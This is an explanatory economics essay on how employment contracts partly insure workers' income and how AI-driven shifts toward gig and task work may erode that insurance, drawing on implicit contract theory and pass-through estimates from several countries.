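# Automation and the income insurance that employment contracts provide

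## Income risk, work arrangements and the argument in outline

An employment contract exchanges labour for pay, and in most jobs it also partly insures the worker's income. A restaurant's takings rise and fall from month to month while its cooks' wages stay much the same. The owner keeps the surplus of a good month and covers the shortfall of a bad one. Economists call this an implicit contract, meaning an unwritten, self-enforcing understanding that an employer will keep pay, and to some extent jobs, steady in exchange for lower average pay. The idea goes back to Frank Knight in 1921, and Martin Baily and Costas Azariadis built formal models of it in the 1970s.

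Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the terms on which people work as well as how much they earn. Work that an employee once did in a lasting job can become a series of short engagements, a single paid task, or something software does alone. A person who moves from a job to short engagements may earn as much on average and still have less protection in a bad month.

### Labour income as an asset

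For most people, the right to future pay is worth more than anything else they have. Economists call its value human capital and measure it as the sum of all the pay a person can still expect, with later years discounted because money in hand today can earn interest. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a 55-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and plans to work for ten more years has human capital of about $427,000. If her house and savings are worth $200,000 together, human capital makes up just over two thirds of her wealth.

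She is fairly typical. *Risk Sharing within the Firm* (Pagano, 2019) reports that human capital still accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of total wealth at age 55, depending on education. This figure is based on American survey data from 2007. At the start of working life, the share is nearly 100 per cent.

Workers cannot easily spread or insure the risk to their future wages. A shareholder can spread money over hundreds of companies, and a homeowner can buy fire insurance, but most people hold one job at a time and cannot sell shares in next year's wages. Banks will lend only so much against future pay. Pagano explains that a lender or insurer can hardly observe whether someone is working hard to keep a job or searching hard for a new one, and can recover little from a borrower who has no other assets.

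### Kinds of shock

A shock is a change in income that the person did not foresee. A pay rise already written into a contract does not count, and neither does a fall in income because someone chooses to spend a year studying. Guiso and Pistaferri (2019), in *The insurance role of the firm*, report an estimate for Norway that excludes the income swings workers share with their employers. About four fifths of the remaining variation reflected choice, and only one fifth was risk.

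Shocks differ in how long they last. A transitory shock soon fades, as when a slow season cuts overtime. A permanent shock stays. If the 55-year-old loses $5,000 in one bad year, she is $5,000 poorer. If her pay falls by $5,000 in every year she has left, she loses about $43,000, a tenth of her human capital. Guiso and Pistaferri write the unexpected part of a worker's (logarithmic) pay that has nothing to do with the employer as

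*v*ₜ = *P*ₜ + *η*ₜ, with *P*ₜ = *P*ₜ₋₁ + *χ*ₜ.

Here *η*ₜ is the transitory shock of year *t*, which affects the sum only in that year, and *χ*ₜ is the permanent shock, which enters *P* and remains in every later year. They split shocks to a firm's revenue in the same way. Job loss often brings both a transitory shock, the spell without pay, and a permanent one, lower pay in the next job. Pagano cites American research in which workers' wages fell by 15 per cent and stayed lower after their employer went bankrupt.

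Shocks also differ in how many people they hit. A bakery that loses its largest customer suffers an idiosyncratic shock, one confined to a single firm or worker. A recession is an aggregate shock, which hits many at the same time. If each of 1,000 workers has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing a job in a given year, about 50 will lose their jobs. In nineteen years out of twenty the number will fall between roughly 36 and 64, which is predictable enough for a common fund to cover. If a single event threatens all 1,000 jobs together, the fund owes almost nothing in most years but must pay every worker at once when the event occurs. Pooling the workers does not reduce an aggregate risk, though others, such as shareholders or future taxpayers, can still take it on.

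A shock can be idiosyncratic or aggregate, and either kind can be transitory or permanent. A broken leg is usually an idiosyncratic and transitory shock. When software takes over the main task of a whole occupation, the shock is aggregate and permanent, which is the hardest combination for any insurer to cover.

### What a steady income is worth

A worker with an equal chance of earning $60,000 or $30,000 next year has an average, or mean, income of $45,000. Most people would rather have $45,000 for certain than take that gamble, a preference economists call risk aversion. It arises because an extra dollar matters more to a person with few dollars than to a person with many.

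To put a number on it, one needs a rule that turns income into well-being, or utility. A common choice is the logarithm, which treats equal percentage changes as equally important: going from $30,000 to $60,000 adds as much utility as going from $60,000 to $120,000. The gamble's expected utility is then

½ ln(60,000) + ½ ln(30,000) = ln √(60,000 × 30,000) ≈ ln(42,430).

So the worker would be as content with a certain $42,430, which is the certainty equivalent of the gamble. The gap between that sum and the mean, about $2,570, is the risk premium, the amount of average income the worker would give up to avoid the uncertainty. Any steady wage between $42,430 and $45,000 is better for this worker than the gamble and costs an employer less, on average, than paying $60,000 in good years and $30,000 in bad ones.

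The premium shrinks quickly as the swings narrow. If the two incomes are $50,000 and $40,000, the mean is unchanged, but the spread falls to a third of its original width and the premium to about $280, roughly a ninth of what it was. An employer can therefore leave some risk with the worker and still remove most of its cost. The premium also depends on how much a person dislikes risk. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 1, whereas Guiso and Pistaferri use 3, which they describe as standard. At 3, the original gamble is worth as much to the worker as a certain income of about $37,950, and the premium rises to $7,050.

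### Insurance, saving, borrowing and redistribution

Insurance moves money from the lucky to the unlucky, under terms they all accepted before anyone knew who would be which. If a thousand workers face the $60,000 or $30,000 gamble independently, they can agree that everyone with a good year pays $15,000 into a fund and everyone with a bad year draws $15,000 out, leaving each with about $45,000. Social insurance works the same way on a national scale. As AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* describes it, workers, employers or both pay into a common fund, and people who meet set conditions draw benefits from it.

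Saving moves a person's own money from one year to another. It works well against small, temporary shocks, but a worker whose first year is bad has nothing to draw on, and in the example one worker in eight starts with three bad years in a row. Many households have little saved. Native Finance's *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation Pressures* (2026) reports that in a Federal Reserve survey of October 2025, 63 per cent of American adults could cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent. Borrowing moves money from later years to the present, and the borrower must repay even if the later years are bad too. Relatives often help. The Federal Reserve found that 47 per cent of adults aged 18 to 29 had received help with an expense from someone outside their household in the previous year.

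Redistribution can look like insurance. Suppose one person always earns $60,000 and another always earns $30,000. A transfer from the first to the second narrows the gap, but neither faced any risk, so it insures nobody. Real programmes usually combine insurance and redistribution, because some people know from the start that they are more likely to need help.

That last fact creates two problems for insurers, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection occurs when people who expect a loss tend to buy the most insurance, which raises the price and drives others away until a voluntary scheme may no longer work. Moral hazard occurs when insured people tend to take less care to avoid the loss. An employer knows its workers better than an outside insurer does, which gives it some advantage in dealing with both problems.

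### Employees, contractors, gigs and tasks

An employee works under an employer's direction, usually for an hourly wage or a salary and with no fixed end date. An independent contractor runs a business that sells services to clients. The distinction determines which legal protections apply, and governments keep changing it. On 19 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a new rule for making this distinction under the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, to take effect on 22 January 2027. Its two core factors are the nature and degree of control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss through initiative or investment. American law thus classifies workers partly by who carries the risk. Actual practice matters more than the wording of a contract. The rule does not change tax law or state law, so one person can be an employee for some purposes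 and a contractor for others.

Gig work has no agreed definition. Here it means short engagements, often found through a platform, done by people usually treated as self-employed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has tried to measure a narrower group, people who find short jobs or tasks through apps that also arrange payment. A ride-hailing driver fits both descriptions.

Payment by the task can go with any legal status. A garment worker who earns a fixed sum per shirt may be an employee, and a freelance translator may charge by the document. Workers paid this way lose their income when the tasks stop, even if they are ready and willing to work.

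Because none of these terms directly shows whether a working relation will last, statisticians also classify some jobs as "contingent". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions About Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements July 2023* says that people in these jobs lack an "implicit or explicit contract for ongoing employment". A worker hired to hang decorations for a town's centennial is contingent, but a freelance writer who has worked for ten years and expects to continue is not, even if no client has promised anything beyond the next article. The Bureau's *Table A. Employed people with contingent and alternative work arrangements, July 2023* (2024) shows that 4.3 per cent of employed Americans were contingent in their main job that month and 7.4 per cent were independent contractors.

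### The argument in four premises

The worry about AI and income insurance can be set out as follows.

1. Employers insure their workers' income against part of the risk of doing business.
2. This insurance depends on a lasting employment relation.
3. AI reduces the number of such relations, by moving work to gigs, to single tasks or out of human hands.
4. Nothing else now fills the gap.

If all four are true, households will bear more income risk than they did before.

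Records that match workers to their employers, which Guiso and Pistaferri review for several Western countries, support the first premise. A critic would object that most estimates from these records cover only workers who keep their jobs, and so leave out layoffs.

The case for the second is that an employer who supports a worker through a bad year expects to recover the cost in later, better years, while a client who hires someone for an afternoon cannot count on later years. Guiso and Pistaferri expect the employer's role as insurer to fade as work becomes more contingent. But they also point out that gig work can itself cushion a loss, because someone who loses their main job can start driving for Uber or Lyft.

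Many economists think AI is likely to push more people into gig and contract work, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. Platform work was growing fast before AI could have had much effect on it. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012–2023* counts about 5.6 million Americans with income from it in 2023, three times as many as in 2019. Sceptics of the third premise can point out that the wider freelance workforce shrank over the same years, and that *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes the nature, timing and size of AI's economic effects as highly uncertain.

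The main public programme in the United States is unemployment insurance, which replaces part of the wages of people who lose their jobs involuntarily. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that eligibility is limited and that claims have not risen with unemployment in 2026. The New York Times adds that most new graduates cannot draw benefits because they have not worked long enough. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* takes the opposing view that unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states, has coped well with past technological disruption, and that strengthening it matters more than creating a rival programme.

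The conclusion is about risk and leaves open whether households end up worse off. Workers pay for an employer's insurance through lower average wages, so those who lose the insurance might get some of that money back. In the example above, a worker who gives up a steady $42,430 for an uncertain income of $60,000 or $30,000 bears far more risk but earns $2,570 more on average, and is no worse off. If the steady wage had been $44,000, the same change would leave the worker worse off by the equivalent of about $1,570 a year.

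## Implicit contracts: why an employer would insure a worker

### From Knight to the 1970s

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight imagined an economy in which everyone knew the future. Managers would do routine work like everyone else, because there would be nothing to decide. In the real economy, someone has to judge what to make and what it will sell for, and someone has to bear the loss when that judgement is wrong. Knight thought people differ in how far they trust their own judgement and how readily they act on it. The confident take charge of the business, promise the more cautious "a specified income", and keep whatever is left.

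He argued that few people would guarantee the results of another person's work without the power to direct it, or accept direction without such a guarantee.

Half a century later, Martin Baily (1974), Donald Gordon (1974) and Costas Azariadis (1975) used the idea to explain a puzzle about recessions. In a simple market, a fall in demand for labour should lower everyone's wage. Firms instead tend to lay off some workers and keep paying the rest the same wage. *Implicit Contracts and Fixed Price Equilibria* (Azariadis and Stiglitz, 1983) gives the example of the Great Depression, when American employment collapsed between 1929 and 1933 but real wages rose slightly.

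The three economists treated a job as a long-term arrangement rather than a daily sale of labour. In their models, the worker and employer agree in advance how much the worker will do, and for what pay, in every state the business might be in. Hardly any real employment contract lists these terms. Rosen (1985), in *Implicit Contracts*, a survey of the field, says that the models should be read as if the two sides had written them down. He borrows Arthur Okun's phrase "invisible handshake" for the understanding between them.

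### The case for a flat wage

Suppose a firm earns $66,000 per worker in a good year and $36,000 in a bad one, after all costs except labour, and good and bad years are equally likely. The firm could pay $60,000 in good years and $30,000 in bad ones, which is the gamble from the previous section, and keep $6,000 either way. It would then pay an average of $45,000 per worker, but a worker with logarithmic utility values the gamble at only $42,430.

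Both sides can gain by moving pay from good years to bad. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone earning $30,000 as to someone earning $60,000, so the worker would give up as much as two dollars of good-year pay for one more dollar in a bad year. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about its average profit, would accept as little as one dollar in return. Any price between one and two dollars benefits both. The table lists some wage offers that the worker finds equally attractive.

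| Pay in a good year | Pay in a bad year | Average cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| $50,000 | $36,000 | $43,000 |
| $45,000 | $40,000 | $42,500 |
| $42,430 | $42,430 | $42,430 |
| $40,000 | $45,000 | $42,500 |

The cost falls until the two wages meet and then starts to rise again. The same holds for any risk-averse worker and any odds. Let *p* be the chance of a good year, *w*_H and *w*_L the wages in good and bad years, and *w*₀ the certain income the worker could get elsewhere. The firm chooses the two wages to minimise its average cost,

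*p* *w*_H + (1 − *p*) *w*_L,

while giving the worker at least as much utility as *w*₀ would:

*p* *u*(*w*_H) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*w*_L) = *u*(*w*₀).

At the cheapest combination of wages, the last dollar of pay must add the same utility in both kinds of year. Each year's probability multiplies both the firm's cost and the worker's utility, so the probabilities cancel and the condition becomes *u*′(*w*_H) = *u*′(*w*_L), where *u*′ is the utility of an extra dollar. For a risk-averse worker, *u*′ falls as pay rises, so the condition holds only if the two wages are equal. The firm therefore pays *w*₀ in both good and bad years.

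Pagano assumes that there are more workers than jobs, so competition pushes the wage down to *w*₀ and the firm keeps the whole risk premium. If workers are scarcer, they keep some of it, and the flat wage settles between $42,430 and $45,000, where both sides are better off than with the gamble. The firm now bears the risk. At a wage of $44,000, it makes $22,000 per worker in a good year and loses $8,000 in a bad one, where before it made $6,000 every year, but its average profit rises to $7,000.

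Azariadis and Stiglitz picture the firm as three departments. The production department credits the worker with the value of the work done, say $60,000 in a good year and $30,000 in a bad one. The insurance department takes a premium in good years and adds a payout in bad ones, and the accounting department pays the worker the total. With a flat wage of $44,000, the premium is $16,000 and the payout is $14,000. In their own version the insurance is actuarially fair, so premiums and payouts balance on average. The wage in this example would then be $45,000.

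### Why the employer and not a bank or an insurer

The derivation depends on the firm being indifferent to risk. Knight's explanation was that bold people start firms. Modern accounts rely more on the stock market, where an investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies loses little when one of them has a bad year. Pagano points out that such investors should not demand a higher return for a risk confined to one firm, so even cautious shareholders will price that risk as if they were risk-neutral. A group with several lines of business can also spread risk internally by moving staff from a shrinking line to a growing one.

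Many employers are in a weaker position to insure their workers. Most firms are not listed on a stock exchange, and Guiso and Pistaferri note that their owners often have much of their wealth in the business. A bad year hurts these owners too, so they will want workers to share the loss. A firm close to bankruptcy may be unwilling to insure its workers against a lasting shock at all.

Economists disagree about whether employers can insure workers against shocks that hit many firms together. Rosen holds that employers can insure only risks that society as a whole can spread. Pagano thinks they can insure more than that, but that shareholders will demand a higher return for bearing risk they cannot diversify. He cites a 2019 study of electricity generators, which found that firms more exposed to industry-wide shocks paid equally stable wages but had less stable payouts to shareholders.

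Even if shareholders end up with the risk, workers have only limited ways to insure themselves through financial markets without the employer. Some save or use credit cards, but no one can sell shares in future wages, and lenders are wary for the reasons given in the previous section. An outside insurer would have a further problem, because the worker and the employer together decide what the worker earns. If an insurance company promised to top up any salary that fell to $30,000, an employer and a worker could agree on $30,000 on paper, collect the money and split it. An employer that insures its own staff has no one to collude with, and it knows them better than an outsider does.

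The employer can also get its money back. When it pays a worker more than their work currently brings in, it is in effect making a loan. If the worker is still there in better years, the employer can recover the loan without going to court, by paying less than the work then brings in.

Financial markets therefore end up providing much of the insurance, with the firm as intermediary. A steadier wage bill makes profits more volatile. Pagano reports that companies where labour takes a large share of revenue have profits that are more sensitive to economic shocks and shares with higher expected returns. He also describes a model by Jonathan Berk and Johan Walden in which workers who can easily change firms are paid what they produce and make their own investments, while those whose skills tie them to one firm get a long contract that insures them.

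### When the firm keeps a worker it could dismiss

A flat wage does little to protect a worker who loses the job. To study that risk, Pagano changes the model so that in the bad state the firm takes in less than its non-labour costs, and staying open loses it an amount *f* before wages. A dismissed worker loses *l*, which covers the burden of searching for work and the lost value of skills. To isolate the risk to the job, Pagano assumes that workers care about average pay and *l*, but not about swings in pay.

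Let *y* be the firm's revenue in the good state, which has probability *p*, and let *w*₀ be the average pay for which people will take a perfectly safe job. A firm that plans to close in the bad state has to compensate its workers for the danger. It must offer average pay of *w*₀ + (1 − *p*)*l*, which leaves an expected profit of

*p* *y* − *w*₀ − (1 − *p*)*l*.

A firm that promises to stay open, and whose workers believe the promise, can hire at *w*₀ but has to absorb *f* whenever the bad state arrives. Its expected profit is

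*p* *y* − *w*₀ − (1 − *p*)*f*.

The two expressions differ only in the last letter, so the firm does better to keep its workers if *l* is greater than *f*, that is, if they would lose more from dismissal than the firm would lose by carrying on. The probability of the bad state does not affect the choice, because a higher probability raises the cost of both policies in the same proportion.

Public benefits can make dismissal cheaper for the firm than keeping the worker, because they reduce the worker's loss, *l*. If *L* is the full loss from unemployment and *γ* the share of it that benefits cover, then *l* = (1 − *γ*)*L*. Suppose *L* is $20,000, *f* is $10,000, and the odds of a bad state are even. When benefits cover 40 per cent of the loss, *l* is $12,000. A firm that planned to dismiss the worker would have to add $6,000 to average pay, while keeping the worker costs $5,000 on average,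 so the firm keeps the worker. When benefits cover 60 per cent, *l* falls to $8,000 and the extra pay to $4,000, so dismissal is cheaper. The firm switches to dismissal when *γ* rises above 1 − *f*/*L*, which is 50 per cent in this example.

When public insurance covers 60 per cent of a worker's loss, the firm may dismiss a worker to avoid a $10,000 loss even though the dismissal costs $20,000 in all. The worker bears $8,000 of that cost and the public pays $12,000. Neither side is acting unreasonably, because neither has reason to count the public's share unless the firm's contributions rise with each dismissal. Public insurance therefore crowds out the insurance the firm would otherwise provide. Azariadis and Stiglitz described the same arrangement in 1983, in which workers accept in advance that some of them will be laid off in a slump because a layoff moves the cost of insuring them from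 the firm to the state.

The basic theory of implicit contracts is bad at explaining layoffs. Workers who dislike risk should prefer a contract that cuts everyone's hours in a slump to one that lays off a few of them. If part-time work is too inefficient, the firm should lay off some workers but insure them with severance pay. In the standard model with full information, this insurance is so generous that the workers who keep their jobs would rather have been laid off, which is seldom true of real layoffs. Rosen concludes that contracts must be incomplete for the theory to produce layoffs that leave people worse off.

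### Effort, promises and outside offers

Insurance weakens the reason to work hard. Suppose that effort raises the chance of a good year by Δ and has a cost *c* to the worker, measured in utility. If the employer cannot see the effort, the worker will make it only if

*u*(*w*_H) − *u*(*w*_L) ≥ *c*/Δ,

which rules out a flat wage. The weaker the link between effort and results, the larger the gap in pay has to be. With logarithmic utility, if the effort is as unpleasant as a 2 per cent pay cut and raises the chance of a good year by ten percentage points, good-year pay must be about 22 per cent above bad-year pay. If it raises the chance by only five points, the gap must be about 50 per cent.

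Secure jobs also become more expensive to offer when firms need to motivate effort, because the threat of dismissal is cheaper than a bonus. In the earlier example, the firm had an *l* of $12,000 and an *f* of $10,000. Suppose that effort now raises the chance of a good year from 50 to 60 per cent and costs the worker *c* dollars. If the job is secure, the firm must pay a good-year bonus of 10*c* to get the effort. The bonus averages 6*c*, which is 5*c* more than the effort costs the worker. With a 40 per cent chance of a bad year, the advantage of keeping the worker on is worth 0.4 × $2,000, or $800. The firm therefore guarantees the job only if *c* is below $160, whereas before it would always have done so. Pagano infers that firms with secure jobs should let pay vary more than other firms do.

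Employers may be tempted to cheat too. If pay depended on results that only the firm could see, the firm would gain by reporting a bad year every year. A fixed wage also has the advantage of removing that temptation. Job security is harder to make credible. The promise to stay open saves the firm money when it hires, but once the bad state arrives, the firm would be $10,000 better off breaking it. Shareholders may also prefer risky projects, because they keep the gains if the projects succeed, while workers and creditors share the losses if they fail.

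Employers keep their word mostly to protect their reputation, though labour law and unions help. Pagano recounts how Carlo De Benedetti, then chief executive of the Italian carmaker FIAT, told Gianni Agnelli in 1976 that the company had to lay off 25,000 people. Agnelli, whose family controlled FIAT, thought for two days and refused. De Benedetti resigned, and said decades later that he had been right from the company's standpoint. Giving employees seats on the board can also help. In German firms where employees held half the seats, a 2018 study found that skilled staff were protected from layoffs when their industry suffered and that their wages were 3.3 per cent lower. Unskilled blue-collar workers were not protected.

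Strong unions can instead discourage firms from offering job security, because people who cannot lose their jobs have less reason to moderate their wage demands. In Pagano's bargaining model, the union sets the wage some of the time and the firm sets it the rest of the time. If a worker brings in $30,000 in a poor year and $45,000 in a middling one, and *l* is $12,000, the firm stops offering job security once the union sets the wage more than about 74 per cent of the time.

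Workers can break the bargain by leaving. A worker on a flat $44,000 who could earn $60,000 elsewhere in a good year has a strong incentive to leave after being insured through the bad years. If every such worker did this, the firm would collect no premiums.

Harris and Holmstrom (1982), in *A Theory of Wage Dynamics*, studied the insurance firms can offer when neither the firm nor the worker initially knows the worker's ability and both learn about it from the worker's output. In their model, wages never fall with age and rise only when a worker's market value exceeds the current wage. The firm insures workers against turning out less able than expected but cannot keep the gains from those who turn out better.

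A two-year example shows how workers pay for insurance against a wage cut. New recruits each produce $45,000 in the first year. In the second, half turn out to produce $55,000 and half $35,000. The firm must pay the more productive half $55,000 or lose them. Ignoring interest, a firm that breaks even and never cuts pay can offer a starting wage of about $41,670, which the less productive half keep in the second year instead of dropping to $35,000. Everyone pays the premium of about $3,330 in the first year, before anyone knows who will need the insurance, so nobody can avoid it by resigning later. But people who leave because of illness or family also lose what they have paid in, and an employer might even make the job unpleasant so that workers quit and it keeps the money.

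This insurance can disappear when firms compete hard for talented workers from the start. Pagano describes a model in which some firms quickly find out who is talented and others never do. Suppose half of all recruits are worth $90,000 each to a firm and the other half lose it $10,000 each. A firm that never finds out who is talented can pay everyone $40,000. A firm that does find out dismisses the loss-making recruits and has $45,000 per recruit, enough to give everyone that sum as wages or severance pay. But if talented workers can leave for $90,000, nothing remains for the others, and a cautious person will choose the $40,000 job at a firm that never learns who is talented. A public scheme can restore the better outcome because talented workers cannot opt out of it.

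Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, assumed that either side could walk away at any time without penalty and asked which agreements neither would ever want to break. In the best of these, each possible market wage has a fixed range around it, and the contract wage changes only when it falls outside the current range, by the least amount needed to get back in. Suppose the range is $29,000 to $41,000 in a slump, $39,000 to $50,000 in normal times and $48,000 to $62,000 in a boom. A worker hired at $44,000 in normal times goes up to $48,000 in a boom and stays there when the boom ends. A slump lowers the wage to $41,000, where it remains when business recovers. Over this period the market wage might move between $30,000 and $60,000, while the worker's pay stays between $41,000 and $48,000.

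The rule follows from nearly the same reasoning as the flat wage. If pay is due to fall next year and the firm would not then be on the point of ending the contract, the two sides can gain by paying a little less now and a little more next year. So pay falls only when the firm would otherwise end the contract, and rises only when the worker would. In a later survey, *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (2007), Thomas and Worrall judge the evidence generally very supportive of a one-sided version, in which firms keep their promises and workers are free to leave.

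A range of this kind exists only because both sides have something to lose if the relationship ends. More generally, MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) state that an unwritten agreement can enforce itself only if the two parties together gain sufficiently more from continuing it than from parting, which rules out one-off engagements.

### Other reasons for steady pay

Pay can be steady for reasons unrelated to insurance. Some explanations involve rent-sharing, in which workers with bargaining power take part of a firm's above-normal profits. Guiso and Pistaferri warn that studies of rent-sharing and of risk-sharing use the same method and look for the same thing, a link between a firm's fortunes and its workers' pay. A weak link may mean that the firm insures its workers well, or that they lack the bargaining power to claim a share of the profits.

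Efficiency wages are another possible explanation for steady pay. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) argue that firms pay more than they need to so that workers will fear losing the job and not slack. Such a firm has a reason not to cut pay in a slump, because a cut would weaken the threat of dismissal. Its workers get more than the market requires, whereas insured workers accept lower average pay. The two theories also differ on what happens when unemployment benefits rise. In Pagano's model, workers in risky jobs then need less compensation, so wages can fall. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's, dismissal hurts less, so firms have to pay more to keep people working.

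Stiglitz's *Theories of Wage Rigidity* (1984) favors efficiency wages and argues that implicit contracts do not convincingly explain the rigid wages that accompany unemployment in recessions. Versions of the theory in which only the employer knows how business is going can produce too much employment as easily as too little, and employers do not use the kinds of contract these versions imply. The objection is strong against implicit contracts as a theory of recessions, but weaker against the narrower claim that employers smooth the pay of the workers they keep.

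Truman Bewley interviewed personnel managers and others in the labour market for a study published in 1999, and found support only for theories in which pay cuts damage morale. Employers who think this way would hold wages steady in a bad year without intending to insure their workers. But workers still get a steadier income when their employer avoids pay cuts for fear of resentment.

Employers may also have market power. If workers cannot easily find another job, a firm can pay them less than they produce and need not raise wages much when business improves. Talesara and Wickard (2026), in *Monopsony with Dynamic Wage Contracts*, try to separate market power from insurance using US Census records that match workers to firms. They examine how wages change after a firm's business temporarily improves. If workers did not mind risk, the firm would raise pay sharply to attract more of them and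 then quickly lower it. If they do mind risk, the raise should be small and lasting.

The records show a small, lasting rise. When Talesara and Wickard fit their model assuming that workers are indifferent to risk, it predicts an average wage response almost three times as large as the real one. When they include risk aversion, they estimate that employers hold the average wage 8.3 per cent below what workers produce. A standard method that ignores insurance would have put the gap as high as 26 per cent. These figures depend on the model, but Talesara and Wickard also have more direct evidence. Firms that have trouble raising money pass more of their shocks on to wages, as one would expect if keeping pay steady costs the firm money.

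Their estimate of risk aversion is about 6, twice the value that Guiso and Pistaferri treat as standard. A worker that risk-averse would give up roughly 3 per cent of pay to avoid an even chance of earning 10 per cent more or 10 per cent less.

The reason pay was steady matters most to workers whose pay stops being steady. Those who accepted a lower wage in return for insurance might get that money back when the insurance ends, but there is nothing to recover if pay was steady because of morale or because workers had nowhere else to go. The evidence that workers accept lower wages for security is mixed. The German board members' colleagues took a 3.3 per cent cut for it, but the American studies of the early 1980s that Rosen reviews found that jobs with riskier hours or earnings paid little or nothing extra.

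## How much income insurance employers provide in practice

If employers insure their workers, pay should hardly change when one firm does unexpectedly well or badly. Testing this requires data on both the firm's performance and each worker's pay, and for a long time few economists had both. Many early studies instead compared wages with the average profits of a whole industry. But an industry-wide boom raises wages anyway, because firms in the industry compete for the same workers, so we learn little about insurance from a link between the two.

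### Matching Italian firms to their workers

Guiso, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2005), in *Insurance within the Firm*, combined two sets of Italian records for 1982 to 1994. One came from a service that collects company accounts for banks. The other came from the social security agency and held the earnings of everyone in private employment whose birthday fell on one of two randomly chosen days. Both included the employer's tax code, which the researchers used to link 9,203 workers to 4,691 firms.

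They measured a firm's performance by its value added, which is revenue minus the cost of materials and services bought from others. Owners and workers divide this sum between them. Profits would have been a less reliable measure, because firms have some discretion over the profits they report.

The researchers first removed everything that was predictable or common to many firms: the state of the economy, the industry, the region, and the firm's usual level and momentum. What remained was the idiosyncratic shock. They treated each worker's take-home pay in the same way, removing the effects of characteristics such as age, sex and occupation.

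The second step was to separate permanent shocks from transitory ones. This is harder because the accounts for a bad year do not show whether the firm will recover, so the years before and after are needed too. Suppose value added falls unexpectedly by 10 per cent. If the shock is transitory, value added rebounds the next year, and the changes for the previous year, this year and the next are 0, −10 and +10, which sum to zero. If it is permanent, the changes are 0, −10 and 0, which sum to −10. A three-year sum that differs from zero therefore points to a permanent shock.

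Let Δ*f*ₜ be the unexplained change in the firm's (logarithmic) value added in year *t*, Δ*w*ₜ the unexplained change in the worker's pay, and *S*ₜ the sum Δ*f*ₜ₋₁ + Δ*f*ₜ + Δ*f*ₜ₊₁. The pass-through of transitory and permanent shocks is then

*θ*_T = cov(Δ*w*ₜ, Δ*f*ₜ₊₁) / cov(Δ*f*ₜ, Δ*f*ₜ₊₁),

*θ*_P = cov(Δ*w*ₜ, *S*ₜ) / cov(Δ*f*ₜ, *S*ₜ),

where cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities move together. Permanent shocks drop out of the first ratio because they do not help to predict next year's change. Transitory shocks drop out of the second because they reverse within the three years. The original estimates use a five-year sum, since some transitory shocks in the Italian data take two years to fade.

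Pass-through was 0.069 for permanent shocks (standard error 0.025) and 0.005 for transitory ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So a lasting 10 per cent fall in a firm's value added cuts its workers' pay by about 0.7 per cent, or about €90 a year for someone on the average take-home pay of €13,363. A temporary fall of the same size has almost no effect. The estimate for permanent shocks changed little when the researchers used pay before tax or allowed for changes in the firm's capital and staff, but rose to 0.088 when they gave more weight to workers in small firms.

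Italian pay could have swung much more than it did in the records, even though unions and employers settle most of it for a whole industry. In the machinery industry, the part settled within the firm made up 16 per cent of the wage bill in 1984 and 23 per cent in 1994.

Low pass-through could also reflect workers' weak bargaining power, which is harder to rule out. *Firm-Level Risks, Lifetime Earnings Uncertainty, and Household Savings*, Pistaferri's NBER summary of this research, suggests that distinguishing permanent from transitory shocks may help. Workers who bargain over profits have reason to claim part of even a one-year windfall, whereas an employer insuring their pay would not pass it on to wages. The Italian pattern looks more like insurance, though firms and unions may find it too much trouble to renegotiate pay over a temporary shock.

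The method does not distinguish good shocks from bad ones, so it would fail to identify a firm that shares its gains generously and never cuts pay. Azzalini (2023), in *Business cycle asymmetry of earnings pass-through*, examined the two separately in Swedish records. Outside recessions, firms insured their workers well against bad shocks and passed on good shocks mainly when they were large. In recessions, firms passed on a larger share of the bad shocks.

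### What the insurance is worth

The unexplained part of Italian workers' pay has a standard deviation of 12.7 per cent, which is roughly its typical yearly swing. Guiso and Pistaferri calculate that this would rise to 36.2 per cent if pay moved one for one with the firm's value added (the original paper gives 40 per cent, from a slightly different calculation). Most of the 12.7 per cent comes from the worker's own circumstances, such as an illness or a bonus, and shocks to the firm add less than two percentage points.

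Guiso and colleagues put a price on this protection with a standard approximation, in which the risk premium, as a share of consumption, is half the worker's relative risk aversion times the variance of income. They set risk aversion at 3. For the variance they took the part of next year's value added that nobody could have forecast this year, which is 0.0160 from permanent shocks and 0.0426 from transitory ones. The result is

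3 × (0.0160 + 0.0426) / 2 ≈ 0.088,

or about 9 per cent of consumption. It is easy to mistake this for the value of insurance against permanent shocks alone. A permanent shock keeps building after the first year, and the variance of its full effect happens to be 0.0585, almost the same as the sum above.

By this calculation, a worker on average pay would give up as much as €1,169 a year for the cover that firms already provide, and only €6 more for complete cover. The figure is proportional to risk aversion, and economists disagree about how risk-averse workers are. It falls to 3 per cent with logarithmic utility, and rises to nearly 18 per cent with the risk aversion of about 6 that Talesara and Wickard estimate for American workers.

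The calculation also assumes that workers have no savings or other way to cushion a loss, so Guiso and Pistaferri regard 9 per cent as an upper bound. The true value could be higher, however, because the formula counts one year's surprise at a time, while permanent losses accumulate over a career. The figure is also an estimate of what workers should be willing to pay for the insurance, given their assumed dislike of risk. There is much less evidence on what they actually pay through lower wages.

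### Other countries, and who gets less cover

Other economists have since applied nearly the same method in other countries. The table gives the Italian estimates and those that Guiso and Pistaferri collect from six more countries.

| Country | Pass-through of permanent shocks | Pass-through of transitory shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.014 | not reported |
| Italy | 0.069 | 0.005 |
| Norway | 0.070 | 0.018 |
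| Germany | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| Portugal | 0.092 | −0.001 |
| Hungary | 0.107 | 0.055 |
| United States | 0.140 | −0.010 |

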